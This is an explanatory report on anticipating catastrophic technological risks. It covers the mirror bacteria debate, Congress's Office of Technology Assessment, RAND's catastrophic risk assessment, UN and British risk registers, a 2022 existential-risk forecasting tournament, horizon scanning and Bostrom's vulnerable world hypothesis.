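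Mirror molecules are useful for some of the same reasons that mirror bacteria are frightening. The body breaks them down slowly and often doesn't react to them, so a mirror drug can keep working for longer. Zhu counts dozens in development as treatments for cancer, infections and other diseases, and suggests they could also be used to make calorie-free sweeteners, store data and break down plastic waste. Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, likewise thinks the risks deserve attention but warns against restricting research too early, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

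Adamala and colleagues would not restrict most of this work, so the main dispute is over the mirror ribosome. They would stop short of making one because it might lead fairly directly to a living mirror cell. Zhu wants to build one because it could produce mirror proteins quickly enough to speed up the search for drugs. The World Health Organization's briefing suggests that chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria. That may be true of finished drugs, but it does not fully address Zhu's aim of making and testing many candidates.

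Zhu proposes waiting for a later checkpoint, the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from separate parts. A mirror version would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to legislate. The plan depends on mirror chemistry remaining slow, which Zhu's own research aims to change. If chemists could already make most of the mirror components by the time someone built the ordinary cell, governments might have little time left. They would also have to act quickly, and the rules on screening DNA orders took almost 23 years. Waiting would give regulators better knowledge but less control, which is the trade-off in Collingridge's dilemma.

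Charo identified a different risk, badly worded rules. Early bans on human cloning often covered ordinary laboratory work because legislators had defined cloning poorly. Charo also considers a moratorium to be effectively a prohibition if it doesn't specify what would end it. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that 31% of participants at another workshop opposed an outright ban and 27% supported one, but 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

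### An unusually easy case

The warning about mirror bacteria is the best recent evidence that experts from several fields can find a hazard early. As with nuclear winter, the necessary facts already existed in neighbouring disciplines, but this time researchers combined them before anyone had built the hazard. People looking for catastrophic risks in general asked whether mirror bacteria could be dangerous, and specialists in immunity, ecology and cell-building tested the answer. Neither group had identified the danger alone. Scientists such as Adamala and Glass changed their minds even though the conclusion went against their own research plans, which adds credibility to the warning.

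The mirror bacteria case does not show that such warnings are usually right. Charo told the National Academies workshop that American intelligence officials listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction in 2016, then downgraded it and eventually dropped it from their annual assessments. If the ban on mirror bacteria succeeds, nobody will learn how dangerous they would have been. Money may also have influenced the debate. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that mainstream public funders supported the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have supported much of the alarm. Zhu declared competing interests.

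Conditions also favoured restraint to an unusual degree. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, so a ban would not shut down any known programme. Several of the people best placed to build one helped to write the warning. Building one is too expensive and difficult for casual attempts for now, and the long lead time lets governments act before anyone depends on the technology. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts sought to control them and gave their owners a strategic advantage.

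Agreement is weakest over the mirror ribosome, which could lead to a commercial product. Glass told Noema that a drug company might one day propose to build mirror life and promise to keep it contained. That company would oppose the ban, which has no commercial opponents today.

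## Public offices that look across all technologies

A charity's search for catastrophic biological risks led scientists to the danger of mirror bacteria. Several public bodies have tried to make such searches routine by having one office study every technology or every kind of disaster. These bodies have covered a wide range of subjects but have had almost no power to forbid anything.

### Technology advisers for Congress

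In the 1960s, the US Congress was voting on large technical programmes, and most of the experts who explained them to members worked for the President or stood to receive the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to get independent advice. The law required OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service.

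A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies. OTA could begin a study at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on its director's initiative after consulting the board. It could demand information from federal agencies but ran no laboratories. Its reports set out policy options with their advantages and drawbacks but didn't recommend any, leaving members of Congress to choose.

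OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $21 million in 1995. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for the office's last ten years, and OTA hired many contractors to supply knowledge the staff lacked. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in all. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, partly because outside experts reviewed it thoroughly. Since each Congress lasts two years, members who requested a study on their first day might have only six months left to act on it.

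According to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, OTA reports only occasionally had a clear effect on Congress. One that did was a 1983 review of research on lie detectors, which found no good evidence that they worked for screening employees. Congress temporarily blocked a planned expansion of lie-detector tests at the Defense Department, and in 1988 it barred most private employers from using them on job applicants.

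A 1991 report on climate change had much less influence. OTA identified measures that could have cut American carbon dioxide emissions to between 20% and 35% below their 1987 level by 2015. Congress passed some energy-saving measures in 1992 but nothing on that scale, and in 2015 emissions from energy were about 10% above the 1987 level. OTA gave Congress usable advice in both cases, but banning a test that few voters would miss was far easier than changing how the country used energy.

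OTA was also less cross-cutting than its range of subjects suggests, because it usually studied one technology at a time. A report for the Wilson Center criticized it for missing social effects that could arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact. Employing many kinds of expert does not ensure that anyone will combine their knowledge in the right way. For example, OTA's well-known 1979 study of the effects of nuclear war did not identify nuclear winter, which Crutzen and Birks found three years later.

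### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising a smaller government. According to AIP, a federation of physics societies, congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself. Closing OTA would provide about a ninth of that cut.

Critics gave three further reasons. Ron Packard, the representative in charge of the spending bill, admitted that OTA had done a good job but argued that other agencies did the same work. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that its reports had too often arrived after Congress had decided. Others accused it of political bias, especially over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. OTA doubted the shield would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative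 think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in 1984 but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also questioned the technical accuracy of OTA's first study of the plan. Three outside analysts checked the study at the OTA director's request and commended it, but the Heritage Foundation considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too.

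*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written as Republican leaders prepared to close OTA, describes these complaints as strikingly similar to objections that members had raised before the office existed.

The claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work looks weak in hindsight, because the agencies expected to take over said they could not. Charles Bowsher, head of the congressional audit agency GAO, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that his staff lacked the expertise for most of OTA's high-technology reports. A planning director at the Congressional Research Service also said her agency could not duplicate OTA's work. Cost does not fully explain the closure either, since a proposal to keep a smaller OTA with about a third less money also failed.

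OTA's shortage of defenders probably mattered more. It worked mainly for committee chairs and its own board, so most members of Congress had little reason to fight for it. It also issued no licences and enforced no rules, so closing it did not leave any company or citizen waiting for a decision. Congress ended its funding in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so members could reopen the office by voting to fund it.

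### Replacements and revivals

Congress gradually gave the work of assessing technology to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). From 2002 to April 2020, GAO published 16 technology assessments, or fewer than one a year. In 2019 it set up a larger science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140.

The House of Representatives also voted in 2019 to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* largely blames a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on how government should work, for rejecting a revival. But according to the Congressional Research Service, members of the review panel said they had not evaluated reopening OTA, because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO instead. Their findings suggested that Congress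 needed more help, since committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015 while technology had become more complicated.

AI has revived interest in the idea. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) argued in October for restoring the office, and a few weeks later members of both parties introduced a bill to do so. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) notes that the bill was one of several attempts. None had succeeded by early December 2026. *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that a new office will last only if members of Congress get used to bringing it their questions early. That addresses the weakness that made OTA easy to close, but an office that depends on members using it regularly may hesitate to tell them about hazards they would prefer to ignore.

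### One assessment of six catastrophes

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing threats to civilisation as a whole. They must work with officials from across the government, including NASA, the Treasury and the armed forces, and report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next thirty years. The department must also prepare a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe.

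The department gave the assessment to a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the six hazards in the table below. The Act referred to emerging technologies in general, but of these the assessment covers only AI and synthetic biology, and it treats synthetic biology as a possible cause of pandemics.

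Analysts often compare risks by multiplying the probability of each event by the harm it would do. Willis and colleagues decided not to base their comparison on this calculation. They thought the evidence for some hazards, above all AI, was too thin to support a trustworthy probability. They also thought a single scale would hide more than it revealed, because a volcano and a nuclear war come about in such different ways.

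They instead asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how good the evidence is, how the danger might change over ten years, and what people could do about it. They considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. An event that killed relatively few people but destroyed the ability to govern could therefore count as a catastrophe.

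| Hazard | Expected change over ten years | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Rising, by an unknown amount | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Rising | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe climate change | Rising | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
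| Pandemics | Rising, though better medicine may offset some of the danger | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered germs |
| Asteroids and comets | Constant or falling | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Good: a geological record and observations of the sky |
| Supervolcanoes | Constant | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, poor on when and where |

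The four hazards that people cause or strongly influence are all rising, and the two purely natural ones are not. This supports part of Tanny's case, but it concerns the danger from well-known hazards. Willis and colleagues did not try to measure how quickly new hazards appear, and they judged the direction of each trend without using a common unit.

### What a comparison can reveal

Comparing unrelated hazards can expose gaps that a specialist in one of them would have little reason to notice. At the rates in the table, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in any century is about 0.7%, and the chance of a globally devastating asteroid impact is about 0.001%. Space agencies coordinate their search for dangerous asteroids, but Willis and colleagues found no organised international effort to monitor supervolcanoes. The difference is partly reasonable, because an impact of that size could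 cause human extinction and engineers have some idea how to deflect an asteroid, whereas nobody has a credible way to stop an eruption. But monitoring would give people time to evacuate, and food reserves would help them through the cold years afterwards.

A comparison also shows which protections work against several hazards. Willis and colleagues recommended a mixture of measures. A spacecraft that deflects asteroids protects against only one hazard, but shared measures such as competent government and civil defence would help in nearly every catastrophe and offer some protection even against hazards that nobody has listed.

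Hazards can also make one another worse. Willis and colleagues point out that a severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, and that a world recovering from either would find it harder to organise a defence against an approaching asteroid. An asteroid specialist who overlooked these links could calculate the asteroid's path correctly and still overestimate the chances of deflecting it.

### After the assessment

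*Global Existential Risks* (Pielke 2024) reports that the Department of Homeland Security published the assessment around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. It is unclear whether FEMA has since prepared the strategy that the Act requires or held the exercise meant to test it.

The *Trump Disaster Policy Tracker Timeline* from the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of the administration, cites a *New York Times* report that FEMA's staff fell from 29,000 at the start of 2025 to roughly 23,000. A planning document outlined the possibility of cutting over 11,500 more staff. GAO has recommended that FEMA issue a strategic plan with clear goals and work out what staff it needs. FEMA is unlikely to give much attention to supervolcanoes while it has these staffing and planning problems.

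The law's ten-year reporting cycle is also a poor fit for fast-moving technology, though it suits asteroids well enough because their orbits don't depend on what companies invent. The next report is due in December 2033. Willis and colleagues searched for research published up to 2023, so their account of AI could be a decade old before anyone has to replace it. This is a real example of the second earlier model, in which safety follows a fixed calendar.

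### Technological risk at the United Nations

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) supports the Sendai Framework, an agreement on disasters that governments adopted in 2015 and that runs until 2030. Most people who work under the framework have concentrated on natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes. For the framework's midterm review, UNDRR requested a study from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit in Geneva.

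UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) takes a position close to Tanny's. It argues that technology is making an existential catastrophe more likely, and that the accelerating pace of change makes it harder for those who govern risk to keep up. But it draws a more practical conclusion than Tanny does and concentrates on particular technologies, outlining 30 strategies for governing AI and biotechnology.

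The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance also searched the national reports that governments had submitted to the review, and found that almost none mentioned technological risk, although the Sendai Framework already covers such risks. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who had led foresight work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, offered an explanation at a United Nations meeting in May 2023. He said that it isn't obvious who in governments or the United Nations should handle AI risk, and that the departments that know most about AI usually exist to promote it.

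Later reports tried to decide which hazards deserve attention. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) identified ten hazards, from a list of 302, that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It treated AI and climate change separately, as processes that can create hazards or make others worse. The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* scored each risk by importance, with inaction on climate change first at 37.2 and large-scale pollution second at 36. Such scores are easy to explain to a minister, but two similar scores may rest on evidence of very different quality, a weakness that Willis and colleagues wanted to avoid.

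The study had some success as advocacy. The official review cited it several times, and the summary of the May meeting included a call for disaster specialists to take up technological risk. But UNDRR can't inspect a laboratory or restrict a product. Its influence depends on national governments, and their own reports had barely mentioned the subject.

### Britain's register and the wrong pandemic

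National governments make similar lists for their own use. Britain first published its National Risk Register in 2008 and had issued nine editions by January 2025, about one every two years. Government departments describe a "reasonable worst case" for each hazard they are responsible for, and central officials plot these on one chart of likelihood against impact. The 2023 edition covered 89 risks, from terrorist attacks to volcanic ash.

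The 2017 edition had separate entries for pandemic influenza and newly emerging infectious diseases. Its worst case was up to 750,000 deaths in Britain for pandemic influenza and up to 100 for an emerging disease. By the end of 2023, Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19, over two thousand times the worst case for an emerging disease.

The register rated pandemic influenza among the gravest risks the country faced. But officials had assumed that any disease able to spread through the whole population would be a type of flu, and that a new disease would behave like SARS, which had caused only a handful of cases in Britain. The public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The influenza plans focused on coping with the illness and included little on stopping its spread. Lists of dangerous microbes are also flawed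 because they cover known threats and can miss new ones.

The chart also favours sudden events over slow ones. The 2023 edition looked two years ahead for deliberate attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. Officials classed AI as a "chronic" risk and handled such risks separately. This is sensible for a document that helps emergency services decide what to train for, but it makes the register a poor early warning of hazards that a technology may create ten years from now.

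### Breadth without authority

The best reason for such an office is that some hazards aren't any ministry's responsibility. If the department that understands a technology also has to promote it, someone else must ask what could go wrong. A shared method also lets a government compare hazards that would otherwise never appear in the same document, as the volcano and asteroid example shows.

A shared method can also spread one mistake across a government. The British register assumed new diseases would cause only small outbreaks, so every emergency planner who relied on it made the same mistake. Separate teams working from different assumptions would have wasted some effort, but one of them might have prepared for a coronavirus. Willis and colleagues suggest testing plans against a wide range of scenarios, which would keep the benefits of a common method while making planners less dependent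 on a single guess.

Limited funding partly explains the objection that broad offices have shallow knowledge. Willis and colleagues assigned between one and three people to each hazard and relied on unclassified published research, so they could summarise what specialists knew but add little to it. OTA went deeper by hiring experts for each study, which made its studies slow. The National Academy of Public Administration recommended that Congress add "horizon scans", reports of 20 to 60 pages on issues that might arise. These would be ready sooner, but their value depends on whether people with broad knowledge can forecast well.

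A cross-cutting office's lack of authority is harder to make up for. OTA made powerful enemies merely by doubting that a missile shield would work. An office with the power to forbid technologies would face far greater pressure, and its staff would need to be right about many fields in which they were not the leading experts.

The ozone treaty's scientific panels can't ban anything, but they report to governments that can vote to tighten the treaty's limits. Congress, by contrast, could ignore an OTA report without ever voting on it. Lawmakers could give a broad advisory office more influence by requiring the responsible agency to answer each of the office's warnings in public by a fixed date. The agency would still make the decision, but the warning would be harder to ignore. Some warnings, like the one about mirror bacteria in 2024, concern things that no agency yet regulates, so lawmakers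 would first have to decide who must answer them.

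## Whether generalists foresee hazards better than specialists: a forecasting tournament

An office that looks across all technologies is useful only if people with broad knowledge can foresee hazards. Researchers have tested this by asking generalists and specialists the same questions and scoring their answers. In the largest such test on existential risks, held in 2022, the two groups disagreed widely about the danger, and neither has yet proved to be the better forecaster.

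### Foxes, hedgehogs and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock started this line of research. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on 284 experts who had made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics since the 1980s. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range predictions in their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away contrary evidence.

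A person who has studied only the Soviet Union can still be a fox, because the label describes how someone reasons rather than how broad their knowledge is. So the finding doesn't quite mean that generalists beat specialists.

Tetlock later helped lead a team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The team called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters". Most had no special knowledge of the subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the tournament as proof that tracking people's accuracy can identify forecasters who do much better than a baseline. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), subject experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years and were mostly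 about world politics and economics.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, and the rest studied biological, nuclear or climate risks or existential risk in general. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages:

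1. Participants made their own forecasts.
2. They discussed the questions in teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of debate.
4. Participants saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams and revised their own once more.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped others to forecast better. They could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for questions about later dates, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for these, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will forecast.

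### What each group expected by 2100

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The figures for AI come from a report by Hadshar, those for nuclear weapons from another report by the Forecasting Research Institute, and those for pathogens from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

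| Cause | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The specialists in the first row are experts of every kind, while those in the other rows are only the experts on that hazard, about 30 people for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons. The pathogen figures come from a post-tournament survey that only seven biological specialists answered. The organisers had kept the pathogen questions out of the debate because they feared discussing them might produce dangerous ideas.

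The two groups nearly agreed about natural pandemics, for which there is some historical evidence. They differed most, by a factor of 100, on extinction from an engineered pathogen. Sceptics of AI risk argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, while others replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Much of the disagreement about nuclear war concerned nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, and others doubted that even a global war would.

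Tanny's proposal to restrain the growth of knowledge looks much better with the specialists' forecasts than with the superforecasters'. Clancy asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm if it also makes engineered pandemics more likely. The specialists' forecasts implied a yearly risk of extinction about 140 times higher than the superforecasters' did. In one version of Clancy's model, the specialists' figures make faster science harmful if the future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, only someone who valued the distant future extremely highly would object to faster science.

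### Four months of debate

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in the debate, although both had reasons to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, because people who do so and share what they know should usually converge. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear that events would soon embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

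There are also more mundane explanations. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained about slow written exchanges, hasty notes and fading motivation, and one remembered waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

A smaller project on AI alone brought together 22 people who disagreed about its risks and asked them to find questions that could be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

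### Checking the first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field had almost identical accuracy. Measured in standard deviations, which show how widely scores vary, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

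Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Tetlock reported a similar finding in 2005, though the rules had an advantage in this tournament because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A government would therefore have gained much more accuracy by pooling forecasts than by choosing the right kind of forecaster.

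Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to results that AI systems had in fact achieved by mid-2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | The best models solve nearly all of it |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% | The best models score above 90% |
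| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | AI has moved on to unsolved research problems |

Several AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). About half wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without software that checks each step.

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters in a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. The actual score was about 50%. Accounts of the contest disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, whereas *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the superforecasters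 were the least accurate.

In the 2022 tournament, the specialists were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts better only for AI. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology will advance quickly, as AI did, or slowly, as hydrogen did.

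### Why the answers do not settle who is right about catastrophe

Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This is less surprising given that the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed about 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes could hardly favour either group.

More questions resolve in 2030, and some should help show which group forecasts better. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The forecasts of catastrophe will be much less useful for comparing the groups. AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and superforecasters at 0.01%. If none happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by odds of about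 1.003 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A catastrophe would favour the specialists by 35 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

Reciprocal scoring, which judges forecasters by how well they predict others' answers, is a doubtful substitute for waiting to see what happens. Participants who scored better tended to give lower estimates of risk, but this is doubtful evidence that the lower estimates are more reliable. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better only at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. The method also penalises anyone who notices a real danger before others do and wrongly expects the others' answers to reflect it.

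The specialists were not a random sample either. The organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who choose to work on existential risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Eight of the 14 biological specialists were graduate students, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative. Differences in who signed up may therefore explain as much of the gap between the two groups as the specialists' knowledge does.

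Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples, their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. Trained forecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has measured by how much. Some of the specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median biological specialist expected no biological attack to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Both could be true if the danger comes mostly after 2050 or from accidents, but Williams suggests forecasters may not have connected their estimates of overall risk with the ways it could arise.

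### Finding hazards that nobody has listed

The organisers chose the hazards in advance, as RAND did in its assessment of six catastrophes, so superforecasters could estimate the probability only of hazards that somebody had already thought of. None of the 14 questions on biological risk mentioned mirror bacteria, although a few scientists were already discussing that danger in private.

*Horizon scanning* attempts to do this earlier step methodically. A panel collects possible emerging issues, scores them, debates the leading candidates and publishes a short list. One of the longest-running scans covers nature conservation. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) traces it to the American and European programmes that promoted biofuels from 2006. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, but could perhaps have foreseen it if they had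 been looking. The latest scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), started with 96 issues. A panel of 26 people discussed the top 35 and kept 15.

The organisers reviewed the first list, from 2009, ten years later. *Ten Years On* reports that five of the list's 15 topics had become widely important, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Other panels have done about as well. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites a review that found 14 of 18 long-range predictions about health to be accurate.

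These are good results, but they measure how many of the listed issues turned out to matter. For dangerous technologies, it is more important to know how many important issues the list missed. A panel could be right about all 15 of its choices and still miss the worst issue. The organisers also assessed their own work, partly by how much news coverage each topic had received.

Panels may be better at spreading warnings than at discovering hazards. The marine biologist Richard Thompson described microplastics in 2004, five years before the first scan listed them. The 2026 scan listed mirror-image molecules about a year after the public warning on mirror bacteria. The scan's organisers seem to accept this limit, since Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports that they no longer see prediction as the scan's main value. Spreading warnings is still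 useful, and the conservation scan did it cheaply, on a budget of only £9,000 a year in 2019. The organisers had more trouble with recruitment, and Sutherland and Ockendon wrote that they had "particularly struggled" to find anyone with a good grasp of many new technologies at once.

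## Proposals to govern invention itself

Forecasters will miss some hazards, so several writers have asked what a society would need to survive inventions nobody has foreseen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most thorough answer, which involves far stronger policing and world governance than exist today. Others have proposed milder measures, such as developing protections first or giving up particular lines of research.

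### An urn with a black ball in it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

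Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Few colleagues would stop publishing if Szilard asked them to without saying why, and explaining would spread the secret. If a government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Confiscating all the glass would take years, during which extortionists, fanatics and curious people could destroy many cities.

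The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This is far short of extinction, but 15% is more than twice the share of humanity that the two world wars and the 1918 influenza killed together. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

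- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No institution can reliably settle problems between countries when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

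Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four ways for an invention to be fatal

Easy destruction is only one of the dangers Bostrom describes. Each calls for a different remedy.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
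| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating ability | Nuclear weapons that favour whoever strikes first | Global governance that can bind powerful states |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little harm | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement inside each country |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden risk | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into another form of matter | More caution before first use, by everyone able to try it |

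Nuclear history makes these examples more plausible. During the Cold War, each superpower hid missiles in submarines so that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to strike first in a crisis. Scientists have also badly miscalculated the power of a hydrogen bomb. In 1954, American physicists expected a test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the same community had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

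### Why partial protection is not enough

A simple calculation shows why Bostrom asks for so much control in the case of easy destruction. Suppose an invention lets a million people each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

| Share of the danger removed | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years | Risk in a century |
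|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Removing 90% of the danger from new technology would delay a catastrophe by only a few years, even though a police force that prevented 90% of murders would be very successful. To keep the risk below about 1% a century, governments would have to remove 99.99% of the danger.

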